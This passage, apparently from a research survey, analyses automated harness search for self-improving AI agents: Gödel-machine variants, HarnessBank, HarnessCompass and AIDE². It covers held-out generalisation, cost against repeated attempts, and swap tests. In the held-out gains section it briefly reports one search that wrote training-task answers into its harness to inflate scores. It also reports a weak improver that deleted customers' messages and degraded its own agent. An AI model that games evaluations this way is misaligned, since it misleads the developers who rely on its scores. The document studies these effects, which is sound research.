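Each method worked on two harnesses. It could edit the source code of MiniSWE, but in OpenAI's Codex it could change only the outer layer, such as prompts, settings and "skills" (files of instructions for particular kinds of task). The benchmarks were τ³-Banking, with 97 bank customer-service tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2, with 89 command-line tasks. Wang and colleagues ran one search of 20 generations for each of the 16 resulting combinations. The starting and evolved agents then attempted every task eight times.

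Reliability, the average success rate, rose in 11 of the 16 cases. Coverage, the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once, rose in 10. All 16 evolved agents solved some tasks that the starting agent had never solved, but they also failed every attempt at some tasks that the starting agent had solved. In one banking case, reliability rose from 27.4% to 32.6% while the agent gained 13 tasks and lost 10.

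Some of this turnover must be chance. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task fails all eight attempts 43% of the time, so even if nothing changed, such a task would have about a 25% chance of looking lost and the same chance of looking gained. Other differences are too large for chance to explain. On a database-recovery task, the starting agent destroyed a log file while inspecting it and failed all eight times, whereas an evolved agent copied the file first and succeeded seven times. On a banking task, another evolved agent stopped after opening one of the accounts the customer wanted, and successes fell from five to none.

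Whether the changes helped also depended on the tasks. On test tasks not used in the search, reliability improved in 10 of the 16 cases. Wang and colleagues also tried the banking agents on τ²-bench, which covers shops, airlines and telecoms, and the command-line agents on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. Coverage fell for seven of the eight banking agents, though by at most 1 point from a starting level above 96%. It rose for seven of the eight command-line agents, by 1.8 to 8 points. With MiniSWE, however, reliability rose for all four banking agents and fell for all four command-line agents.

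Of the 11 agents that became more reliable, 8 also cost more per attempt. The extra cost can still be worth it, since one evolved banking agent covered 56.7% of tasks in four attempts at $0.89 per attempt, while the starting agent covered 54.6% in eight attempts at $0.78. The searches cost between about $720 and $2,370. The two most expensive, both by GEPA on the banking tasks, changed reliability by +0.8 and −0.8 points.

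### Taking the agents apart

To find out where the gains came from, Wang and colleagues took eight of the evolved agents and identified two groups of changes in each, A and B. They added each group separately to the starting agent and measured its reliability:

| Tasks and harness | Method | Start | A only | B only | Evolved agent | Interaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | AHE | 27.4 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 0.0 (−4.5 to 4.9) |
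| Banking, MiniSWE | HyperAgents | 27.4 | 34.4 | 32.0 | 32.6 | −6.3 (−11.7 to −1.2) |
| Banking, Codex | AHE | 30.3 | 29.6 | 34.8 | 36.2 | +2.1 (−2.2 to 6.2) |
| Banking, Codex | HyperAgents | 30.3 | 37.2 | 36.5 | 36.9 | −6.6 (−12.6 to −0.6) |
| Terminal, MiniSWE | AHE | 65.9 | 67.7 | 69.1 | 70.2 | Not estimated |
| Terminal, MiniSWE | GEPA | 65.9 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 68.5 | Not estimated |
| Terminal, Codex | AHE | 69.9 | 70.2 | 69.9 | 72.1 | Not estimated |
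| Terminal, Codex | HyperAgents | 69.9 | 69.1 | 68.0 | 72.6 | Not estimated |

The last row looks like the invented planning step. A is a set of new instructions, and B is code that installs software the agent needs to run checks. Each scored below the starting agent when added alone, so a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Yet the evolved agent scored 2.7 points above the starting agent. If A and B were its only changes, their interaction would be 72.6 − 69.1 − 68.0 + 69.9 = 5.4 points.

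On the command-line tasks, however, A and B are selected parts of each evolved agent, which may contain other changes. The missing 5.4 points could therefore come from something Wang and colleagues did not isolate, so they estimate interactions only for the banking agents, where A and B together reproduce the evolved agent.

The differences are also small compared with the noise. A's apparent loss of 0.8 points is about 6 of 712 attempts. Based on the spread between the eight passes, the evolved agent's gain of 2.7 points has a standard error of about 1.7, so even that gain could be luck. This case shows how a strict loop could miss a useful combination, but it is weak evidence that one existed here.

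The banking agent from Codex and HyperAgents gives better evidence of an overlap. Part A inserts guidance when the agent meets a banking task, and part B provides a skill file for the same tasks. A alone raised the score by 6.9 points and B alone by 6.2, so the score with both would have been 43.4 if the gains had added up. The evolved agent, which has both, scored 36.9, about the same as with either part alone. Both parts tell the agent to look up the customer's account, check the exact procedure and finish the whole job, so the second copy of this advice probably added little. A strict loop would have done well here, because after keeping A at 37.2 it would have rejected B for lowering the score to 36.9.

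The other negative interaction, with MiniSWE, is harder to interpret. A gives the agent direct access to the bank's tools, and B is a set of instructions that refer to those tools. To test B alone, Wang and colleagues had to rewrite its instructions for the starting agent's command line, so the B they tested separately differed slightly from the B in the evolved agent.

### Five modules developed separately

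Another way to study combinations is to improve each part of a harness separately and then put the results together. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ModularRSI*, divided a harness into five modules and ran a separate search on each, always from the same starting version. They then combined the five improved modules and ran one more round of changes to remove duplication and conflicts. On Terminal-Bench 2, with three attempts at each of the 89 tasks, the percentages they report correspond to these counts:

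| Harness | Successes in 267 attempts | Gain | Average steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 127 | | 34.7 |
| New context management | 132 | 5 | 35.1 |
| New tool use | 134 | 7 | 41.3 |
| New main loop | 135 | 8 | 40.4 |
| New handling of tool output | 133 | 6 | 22.5 |
| New detection of finished tasks | 132 | 5 | 31.1 |
| All five, after the extra round | 140 | 13 | 35.6 |

The separate gains add up to 31 successes, but the combined harness gained only 13. This apparent large negative interaction depends heavily on the starting version's score, against which every gain is measured. If bad luck lowered that score by just 5 successes, the separate gains would really total 6 and the joint gain would be 8, leaving no shortfall. The loss of efficiency is clearer, because the new handling of tool output reduced the number of steps by a third on its own, while the combined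 harness took slightly more steps than the starting version.

Changing everything at once worked worse. With a similar budget, a search that developed all five modules together ended at 118 successes, and one that could edit the whole harness freely ended at 124, both fewer than at the start. Wu, Ren and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling which change caused which result. Both searches still increased the number of tasks the agent solved at least once, so the lower totals mean it had become less consistent.

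### Keeping weaker versions

A loop that stores candidates scoring below their parents can still find changes that help only in combination. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the full archive search beat the greedy version by about 10 points on SWE-bench. HyperAgents can also keep changes that don't improve the score, so it could have reached the agent that scored 72.6 even if that agent's parts didn't help separately.

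Wang and colleagues tested whether a stricter rule for keeping changes would have discarded the best version of an agent. They took four versions from each of the 16 searches, including the starting and final agents, and identified the best on one set of tasks. They then applied the rules to results from a different set. The methods' own rules kept the best version in 15 searches, while a stricter rule, which required a higher average score and capped losses on individual tasks, kept it in only 6.

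Three of the four lenient rules accepted every version, so they could not miss the best one. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated the chance of picking the best version at random from those that each rule had kept. By this measure, the stricter rule did worse with MiniSWE and better with Codex, where its advantage came from keeping only the starting agent when no later version was better. Its decisions were also based on two attempts at about 20 tasks, so some of its mistakes were probably due to noise rather than to interactions.

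### Choosing parents by their descendants

An archive preserves weaker versions, but a search method still needs a way to choose which ones to build on, usually the agent's own score. To test how well this works, Wang and colleagues made four groups of four evolved agents, had the same improver produce three children from each agent, and measured the children's average improvement over their parent. On the banking tasks, the methods' own selection rules picked the parent whose children improved most on average 17.5% and 8.8% of the time, worse than the 25% expected from a random choice. On the command-line tasks, they picked it 59.5% and 55.7% of the time.

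In all four groups, the agent with the highest test score was not the one whose children improved most. This is less surprising than it sounds, because it would have a 32% chance of happening if scores were unrelated to potential. Improvement is also measured as the children's score minus the parent's, so a parent's lucky score makes its children's improvement look smaller.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, built a search that judges an agent by its descendants. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades, groups that consist of an ancestor and all its descendants. For each agent in the archive, the system pools the test results of the whole clade:

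estimated potential = clade's successes / (clade's successes + clade's failures)

Suppose agent X solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 8 and 7. Its estimate is 27/60, or 45%. Agent Y solves only 9, but its children solve 13 and 14, so its estimate is 36/60, or 60%. A greedy search would build on X, while this search favours Y. If a planning step lowers the score at first but later makes a self-check more useful, the later success raises the estimate of the agent that introduced planning.

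To choose a parent, the system draws a random number for each agent from a distribution based on the successes and failures of that agent's clade, then picks the agent with the highest number. This technique, Thompson sampling, gives agents with few results a wider range of possible numbers, so the search sometimes tries them even if their estimates are low. The draws become less varied as the budget runs out.

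The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a batch of tasks straight away, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one task at a time and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. This second system creates a new agent only when N^α is at least the number of existing agents, where N is the number of test results so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, it needs 100 results before creating an eleventh agent.

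In the experiments, the clade estimate correlated with long-term improvement at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The guides used by the Darwin Gödel Machine and by Robeyns and colleagues' agent had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. The best agent from the new search scored 56.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 53.3% and 50.0% for the best agents from the other two. The test had 60 tasks, of which the agents solved 34, 32 and 30, so the lead could easily be chance. The new search also used 2.38 times fewer processor hours, which is a more substantial difference. Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine later adopted the same way of choosing parents.

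Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that a search that knew the true potential of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's original design. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that developers can repeat tests under the same conditions, and that finding proofs uses no resources. In practice, the search must estimate each clade's potential, and for an agent without children it has only that agent's own results. A first change that lowers the score but would help in combination with later changes therefore still starts at a disadvantage, and its value can show only if the search happens to build on it.

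### Searching for combinations

A loop can also search for combinations deliberately, most simply by treating parts that only work together as one change. One of the evolved agents in *Beneath the Surface* contained code that wrote reminders for particular kinds of task, and a place in the prompt where those reminders appeared. Neither part has any effect alone, so Wang and colleagues kept them in the same group when they divided the agent into parts.

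In *AgentSquare*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2024) made combinations easier to test by giving parts standard connections. They split 16 published agents into modules for planning, reasoning, tool use and memory. Any planning module could then work with any reasoning module, which allowed 1,050 combinations. Running even a simple agent on one benchmark of household tasks cost about $60, so testing all 1,050 at that price would cost about $63,000.

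AgentSquare therefore alternates between two kinds of search. In the first, recombination, a language model reads the earlier results and proposes agents that replace some modules with others from the collection, which can change several modules at once. Another language model predicts the agents' scores, and the most promising agent goes on to the second stage. In that stage, a model writes new modules, and the system adds each one separately to that agent to isolate its effect. The best result becomes the starting point for more recombination.

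The resulting agents beat the best human designs by an average of 17.2% across six benchmarks. Much of the benefit may come from the modules themselves, because random search over them beat every human design on four of the six. A module's value also depended on the task. Self-refine, a published agent that revises its own answers, was the best human design for household tasks but scored zero on travel planning.

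Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, look for combinations across branches of an archive. Their system keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents and adds new ways of deciding what to change:

| Kind of edit | Evidence the agent uses |
|---|---|
| Clonal mutation | The log of one failed task |
| Reaction-norm mutation | Its own logs from two different tasks, at least one of which it failed |
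| Cross-lineage hybridization | Its own log and that of an agent from another branch, on the same task |

In hybridization, an agent that failed a task studies how another agent solved it, then writes a similar feature for its own code instead of copying the other agent's code. This reduces the risk of joining parts that do not fit, although the new feature can still conflict with the agent's existing ones. To make such comparisons possible, the system gives agents extra chances to attempt tasks that others have failed.

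With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the search raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. This gain is much larger than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but the two used different models, and this gain combines all three kinds of edit.

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for comparing logs. Suppose a failed task depends on ten features of the agent, two of them faulty. An editor that changes one of the ten at random has a 20% chance of choosing a faulty one. If a second failed task shares only four of those features, including both faulty ones, choosing among the shared features raises the chance to 50%. In their model, an agent solves a task only if every feature the task needs is correct, so repairing one feature can make another repair more valuable but never less. The model therefore excludes overlaps like those in the banking agents. Their simulations assume that comparing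 logs improves the chance of a successful repair, so they estimate the benefit of that improvement but don't test whether it occurs.

### Removing old parts

Overlaps call for the opposite approach, removing one part at a time to see whether the score falls. An agent with ten added parts needs only ten of these tests. If a loop kept both groups of changes in the Codex banking agent, the tests could show that either group was enough on its own. As a related safeguard, Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm could undo earlier modifications.

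Some newer systems remove parts without testing each one. During its search, ModularRSI merges functions that do similar things. For each task, a language model then activates only the functions that seem relevant. When Wu, Ren and colleagues turned off both features, the combined harness succeeded in 133 of 267 attempts instead of 140, about the same as one improved module alone. This suggests that useful functions can interfere with each other as they accumulate, although a difference of 7 successes could also be noise.

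Wang and colleagues used their findings to revise A-Evolve into a new version, AGE. When possible parents tie, AGE chooses the one that has lost fewer tasks. It diagnoses failures from records of what the agent did, instructs the improver to change dependent parts together while preserving useful behaviour, and accepts a candidate with an equal score if it costs less. AGE was more reliable than A-Evolve in all four combinations of benchmark and harness, by 3.8 to 10.0 points.

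It also beat the best of the other methods each time, but by only 0.9 to 1.6 points. Each result comes from a single search, and Wang and colleagues designed the revisions after studying results on the same two benchmarks. They report scores only for all four revisions together, so it is unclear which ones helped and whether any overlap.

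## Do agent gains hold on new tasks and justify their cost?

To justify the computing power used in a harness search, developers need to show that the new harness does better than the original on held-out tasks. It should also do better than the simplest other use of the same computing power, which is to let the original agent attempt each task several times and submit one of the attempts.

Every search gives an agent many attempts, so it can succeed even if none of the edits helped. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of fixing a certain bug. In five independent attempts, it has a 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%, chance of fixing the bug at least once. A loop that tries five equally good harnesses once each on that bug has the same chance, and its developers may credit the success to whichever edit came just before it.

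### Searching compared with trying again

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two uses of computing power on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from a harness whose only tool ran shell commands, and had five attempts per task. For harness evolution they used AHE, which always builds on the newest version, and turned off its search for existing harnesses elsewhere.

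The table gives average scores for the three models. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in one attempt, and pass@5 is the share solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Method | What changes between attempts | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | Only one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | |
| Parallel attempts | Nothing | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
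| Sequential refinement | The agent reads a summary of its last attempt | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | One harness shared by all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | A separate harness for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

In the runs without tests, neither the agent nor the loop was told whether an attempt had succeeded. Having the agent judge its parallel attempts and pick one added 4.1 points. Harness evolution ended slightly below the original harness, and with GPT-5.4 it lowered the score from 75.3 to 69.7. In the runs with tests, every method could use each task's automatic tests for feedback and for choosing a result. Harness evolution gained 2.1 points in these runs, far less than parallel attempts.

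Wang and colleagues tested whether the harness helped on new tasks by running the search on 45 tasks, choosing a version using 10 others and testing it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 both before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4's score didn't change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points.

With 34 tasks and two runs, changes of that size amount to about one success per model. Chance variation between attempts could by itself give the three-model average a standard error of up to 4.8 points. The result is good evidence against a gain of 15 points, but a real gain of 5 points could have gone unnoticed. With the budget doubled to ten attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 ended 0.3 points below its starting score on the held-out tasks.

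AHE made sensible edits that added reminders about the time limit, shortened very long outputs and blocked the agent from finishing before it had produced the required files. These changes mostly saved time on tasks that the agent could already solve, while a group of hard tasks stayed unsolved. Harness scaling often stored facts about one task, such as which columns of a dataset to count. These facts can help the next attempt at the same task, but not at other tasks.

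### Is the comparison fair?

The 82.0 for parallel attempts counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passes the tests, so its pass@1 and pass@5 are identical. Users couldn't expect this score in practice, because someone who asks an agent to set up a server, for example, usually has no hidden tests to pick the winning attempt. Harness evolution's 69.7 is the score for one attempt with the chosen harness. When both methods are scored on whether any of five attempts succeeds (pass@5), the gap shrinks from 12.3 points to 3.

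The comparison without tests is closer to ordinary use, but it puts harness evolution at a different disadvantage, because developers often have old tasks with tests and can run the search on those even if their users' tasks have none. The held-out experiment matches this situation best. Wang and colleagues left parallel attempts out of that experiment because such attempts produce no reusable harness, but an agent could still have made five attempts at each of the 34 tasks and judged them itself. If this had added about 4 points, as it did on the full benchmark, the self-judged attempts would have beaten the evolved harness.

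Repeated attempts also cost more on every new task, while the search is paid for once. Let S be the cost of the search, c the cost of an attempt with the original harness and c′ the cost of an attempt with the new one. After n new tasks, the new harness has cost S + nc′, and making k attempts at each task with the original harness has cost nkc. The new harness becomes the cheaper option when:

n > S / (kc − c′)

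Suppose the search runs five versions once on each of the 55 training and validation tasks, for 275 attempts. If an attempt costs the same with either harness, searching and then making one attempt per task with the new harness becomes cheaper than making five with the old one after 275/4, or about 69, new tasks. If the new harness costs twice as much per attempt, this takes about 92 tasks. The saving matters only if the new harness performs about as well as the repeated attempts. On the held-out tasks, it performed no better than a single attempt with the old harness, so using it on more tasks would not recover the cost of the search.

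### Games, where changing the harness helped

Wang and colleagues suggest that a search has little to improve on Terminal-Bench, because a shell and a short prompt are enough for most tasks the models can solve and the remaining failures may come from the models' reasoning. They therefore tried games that left more room for improvement, required the agent to learn unfamiliar rules and gave detailed feedback.

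ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules and goals the agent must discover by playing. The score for each level is the squared ratio of human to agent actions, with a cap slightly above human performance, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. The comparison started from VISTA, a strong existing harness, with its memory turned off. These are the average scores on the 25 public games:

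| Model | Fixed harness | Agent may edit its memory | Agent may also write tools, skills and hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

Full control over the harness raised the scores by 79% and 81%. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra with only an editable memory kept misreading small symbols and solved one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote a program that read the symbols from the pixels and compared them in every rotation and reflection. It then solved all six levels in 256 actions.

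The matched budget in this experiment was 2,000 game actions, but running a self-written tool didn't count as an action. The agents with full control averaged 169 and 260 operations on their harnesses per game, most of them tool runs. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra computation that the budget didn't limit.

A second experiment, on five games from EdgeBench, gave both methods 12 hours, including time spent editing the harness. The agents wrote programs to play games such as NetHack or run a simulated theme park. Changing the harness during the run raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, a relative gain of about 11% across the two models, and did better in seven of the ten pairings of game and model. The gain is smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, but the budget is a fairer measure of the resources used.

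Neither experiment tested a harness on a game it had not been adapted to. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) did so for one family of simple puzzle games. The evolved harnesses' best scores on held-out puzzles were 98% for one type and 100% for another. On harder games, room for improvement was not enough, because gains also depended on the model's ability. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 15 to 39 points on four sets of moderately difficult games but nothing on NetHack, which was beyond its ability with any harness the search found.

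### Three studies that found gains on new tasks

Other searches, including most of those in *Beneath the Surface*, have produced harnesses that help on ordinary tasks they were not developed on. Three further studies report clearer gains:

| Search | Held-out tasks | Model that does the tasks | Original harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessBank | Seven benchmarks | Qwen3.6-27B | 42.5 | 53.7 |
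| HarnessCompass | 450 from SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning | 51.6 | 60.4 |
| Multi-task | 339 from five benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Multi-task | The same 339 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 |
| Multi-task | The same 339 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Multi-task | The same 339 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 |

**HarnessBank**, by Luo and colleagues, gained 5.1 to 15.4 points on each of its seven benchmarks, which range from command-line work to mathematics. The gain was statistically significant on all but SWE-bench. Much of the gain came from fixing one problem, which was that Qwen3.6-27B often used up its reasoning allowance and returned an empty answer. When this happened, the new harness turned reasoning off for the next try.

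On the same splits, the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved a significant gain on only one of five benchmarks, and GEPA on none. But both used Qwen3.6-27B to propose changes, while HarnessBank used Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. HarnessBank's lead may therefore come as much from that model as from its search method.

**HarnessCompass** (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, *Harness Compass*, 2026) searched for improvements on only 50 tasks and kept the other 450 for the test. It forbids edits that mention a particular task, test or codebase, and every new rule must state when it applies. It also prompts the agent to report problems with the harness, and keeps only the reports that the record of the attempt supports. In each round it develops two versions separately, one with new code and the other with new guidance, and then merges the useful parts.

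HarnessCompass's search took roughly 15 sets of runs on the 50 tasks, compared with 20 for AHE, which reached 54.7 on the held-out tasks. The difference in rounds is larger, at five against 20, but in the published procedure each HarnessCompass round runs three harnesses on the tasks and each AHE round runs one.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes the multi-task search. The same model solves the tasks and edits the harness, running in that harness for both. In each of five rounds, it attempts 12 new tasks from each of five benchmarks, including command-line work, simulated phone apps and bank customer service. The gains for GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol were statistically significant, and three separate searches with GPT-5.6 Sol ended within a point of each other.

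Xu's original harness was easy to improve on. It was 49 lines long and didn't limit how much output a command could produce or how long it could run. All four models added both limits within two rounds. For the three models that improved, the new harnesses scored only 0.1 to 1.1 points higher than Codex or Claude Code, which were built by engineers, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. So the search mostly caught up with existing practice, although doing this automatically for a new model could still save engineers' time.

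The gains on five further benchmarks depended heavily on faults in the original harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose by 12.5 points, but most of that came from one web-research benchmark, where the score rose from 34 to 90. The original agent had often crashed there because search results were too long for the model to read, and the new harness shortened them. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points and could have been due to chance.

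### What could explain the disagreement?

AHE gained 3.1 points on the 450 held-out tasks in the HarnessCompass study, which could be chance if each harness ran only once per task. This is consistent with Terminal-Bench, where AHE gained nothing. Both studies may therefore be evidence that AHE generalises poorly, and their findings may differ only on harness search in general.

**Models.** Xu found that the stronger model of each family gained more, perhaps because editing a harness is harder than solving a single task. A weak improver can ruin a search. GPT-5.6 Luna's harness deleted old messages, including customers' requests, and the agent then kept repeating itself. Luna treated the repetition as useless and deleted even more. But HarnessCompass gained 8.8 points with GPT-5.4, one of the models that gained nothing with AHE on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, so a weak improver doesn't fully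 explain AHE's result.

**Task variety.** A harness that must work for five kinds of task is less able to rely on tricks that suit only one. In some early experiments, though, Xu ran searches on Terminal-Bench 2.1 alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on held-out tasks still rose from 73.6 to between 79.3 and 88.5. Luna's score rose from 51.7 to as much as 62.1, although it had gained nothing on that benchmark in the search that mixed task types. Variety may help a harness work across different fields, but a gain on new command-line tasks does not require it.

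Those early searches are also evidence that the explanation isn't simply a shortage of budget, because each used only 120 attempts, while five rounds on the 45 training tasks in the AHE experiment would take 225. The searches in HarnessBank's comparison with other methods each used between 780 and 2,310 attempts, so a larger budget may explain part of HarnessBank's success, but not Xu's.

**Rules for keeping changes.** The successful searches required very different gains before keeping a change. HarnessBank requires a significant gain, HarnessCompass requires any gain on its 50 tasks, and Xu's loop accepts every new version that runs, whatever its score. HarnessBank's final harness on Terminal-Bench 2 was just as good without the significance requirement, so a strict rule can't explain why some of these searches succeeded and others failed. Even a simple comparison of scores might have stopped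 Luna's decline, though.

Restrictions on what an edit may contain look more important. The ban on task-specific edits alone raised HarnessCompass's held-out score from 51.6 to 58.4, over three-quarters of its total gain. When the developers then added the agent's complaints as evidence, the score rose on the search tasks but fell to 55.8 on the held-out ones. Merging the two separately developed versions raised the held-out score to 60.4. Each figure seems to come from a single search, so the smaller differences may be partly due to luck.

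Xu's main search also discouraged memorisation by never reusing a training task, so a stored answer could not raise the score in the next round. AHE used the same tasks in every round and lacked this safeguard. One of Xu's early searches, which reused tasks and read only 12 attempts at a time, wrote the answers to training tasks into the harness. Its score on those tasks rose from 31.7 to 55.0, while its held-out score rose by only 3 points.

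**The starting harness.** Xu's search had some easy problems to fix, namely long outputs and commands that never ended. The starting harness in the AHE experiment apparently already had a time limit for commands, since some edits lengthened it. Easy repairs probably don't explain everything, because GPT-5.6 Sol's new harnesses averaged 84.7 on Terminal-Bench, compared with 78.2 for Codex, which already had such limits. Part of that lead arises because Codex shuts down any service it started when its session ends, so it fails tasks that need the service to keep running.

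No study has yet separated these explanations. Researchers could run AHE once with new tasks in every round and once with HarnessCompass's ban, then test both versions on the same 34 Terminal-Bench tasks. They could also start Xu's search from the AHE harness. With so few test tasks, they would need many more than two runs to detect a gain of 5 points.

### Were the gains worth the cost?

None of the three studies that found gains compared the new harness with repeated attempts at the same cost. HarnessBank's results allow a rough check, because Luo and colleagues ran every task three times:

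| Benchmark | Original harness, one attempt | Original harness, any of three | New harness, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 36.1 | 52.8 | 45.4 |
| LiveCode (programming) | 58.1 | 66.7 | 71.8 |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 54.3 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| BrowseComp+ (web research) | 16.9 | 33.8 | 30.8 |
| GDPval (office work) | 43.7 | 58.6 | 52.9 |
| AppWorld (apps) | 41.3 | 67.3 | 56.7 |
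| SWE-bench (bug fixing) | 47.4 | 61.5 | 52.6 |

Three attempts with the original harness would beat one attempt with the new harness on five of the seven benchmarks if the right attempt were always picked. On programming and mathematics, one attempt with the new harness still did better, so repeated sampling can't explain those gains.

Agents are less reliable than tests at picking the best attempt. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, parallel attempts added 14.4 points when test results determined which attempt to keep and 4.1 when the agent chose, a little over a quarter as much. If Qwen3.6-27B chose about as well, three attempts would add roughly 4 points on average across the seven benchmarks, compared with 11 for the new harness. This estimate uses a ratio measured on other models with a different number of attempts, so only a direct comparison could confirm it. The new harness may also use more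 computation per attempt, because it retries empty answers and, on several benchmarks, checks its work before finishing.

Xu reports that the search with GLM-5.3 cost $290. An attempt at a held-out task cost about $0.85 on average, so the search cost as much as about 340 attempts. Someone who would otherwise make two attempts at every task would recover that cost after about 340 tasks, provided that one attempt with the new harness costs no more than one with the old harness and performs as well as two.

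Harnesses that score equally well can differ greatly in running cost. Xu's three searches with GPT-5.6 Sol read similar amounts of text and produced equally good harnesses, but they cost $203, $624 and $650. Model providers give a large discount on text that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, and the two expensive harnesses lost most of it by rewriting older messages before every call. They will keep losing it on every future task unless someone fixes this. The improver's instructions had not mentioned cost.

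How long a harness stays useful also depends on how well its gains carry over to the next model. The HarnessCompass harness, developed with GPT-5.4, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2 to 73.6 on the held-out tasks, less than half of GPT-5.4's gain. On mathematics, HarnessBank's repair for runaway reasoning helped a larger Qwen model almost as much as the original one, but it did nothing for Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned too little. The opposite change raised Gemini's score by 15.3 points but lowered the larger Qwen model's by 15.7 when added to that model's own evolved harness. Developers who switch models every few months may therefore have to pay for a new search before they have recovered the cost of the last one.

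## Does an improved agent make better improvements?

Even if a search produces an agent that does better on new tasks, that doesn't show whether the agent would run the next search any better. Suppose the bug-fixing agent now edits its own code and gains 2 points in its first round and 6 in its fifth. The agent may have become better at improving code, or the code, which also changed between those rounds, may have become easier to improve.

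Chen and colleagues give a minimal example in which a system can be in state A or state B and scores zero in both. Any improver raises the score by 0.1 on average from A and by 0.8 from B. If a run passes through A first and B later, the later improver seems eight times as good as the earlier one, although the two are equally good. Comparing only systems with equal scores would not reveal the mistake, because A and B have the same score.

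The run supplies only two of the four numbers needed to compare the improvers:

| Starting state | Gain by the earlier improver | Gain by the later improver |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | Not observed |
| B | Not observed | 0.8 |

If the later improver would also gain 0.1 starting from A, and the earlier one would also gain 0.8 starting from B, the whole difference comes from the state. If instead the later improver would gain 0.8 from A and the earlier one 0.1 from B, the whole difference comes from the improver. The run's log would be the same in both cases.

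More runs would not settle whether an improved agent makes better improvements. Chen and colleagues prove that if a system's state fully determines its improver, the results of any number of runs are consistent with the improver having no effect. A loop that changes its improver only through its own accepted edits nearly meets this condition.

### The swap test

A swap test provides one of the missing numbers by having both improvers work on copies of the same system. Any difference between the resulting systems' held-out scores must then come from the improvers or from chance. For an agent that edits itself, the later agent has to work on a copy of the earlier agent's code.

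The result may depend on the starting system. An improver that makes small, careful edits might do well with a mature agent and badly with a crude one. Chen and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state whether their result concerns one starting system or an average over several. They also require identical starting files, since systems with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to improve.

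Researchers more often run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a fixed one, as in the comparison of the Darwin Gödel Machine with its fixed-improver version. Such a comparison can show that letting the improver change is worthwhile over a full run. But the two improvers soon work on different agents, and the changing one may do well just because it tries a wider variety of edits. That variety would help the loop, but it would not make the later improver better than the earlier one.

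### AIDE²: a loop that rewrites a research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two nested loops, called AIDE², and a swap test of one of the agents it produced.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a score to raise. It edits the program repeatedly until it has spent a fixed sum of money on its language model and on running its solutions. It then submits the solution it considers best. The tasks involve training machine learning models, finding heuristics for problems like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents.

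In the outer loop, the research agent is itself the program to improve. A second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far. The loop keeps the rewrite only if its grade is higher. For an agent a and T tasks, the grade is:

grade(a) = (1/T) × Σₜ private score of the solution that a submits for task t

The research agent sees only a public score while it works. Its grade is a private score from data it never sees, so an agent that overfits to the public data will tend to get a poor grade. The outer agent sees the grades, which makes these development tasks for the outer loop.

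The starting agent, version 0, was a simplified form of an existing research agent. The outer loop's agent was a production system that engineers at the company Weco AI had developed over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model.

In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the last at step 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built agent's 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. These counts are weak evidence on their own, because a loop with 99 worthless proposals would accept about four by chance.

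The held-out results are more convincing. Srikanth and colleagues tested version 0, version 47 (the best at the halfway point), version 85 and the human-built agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per task | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 10 long programming-contest problems | 10 | Version 85 |
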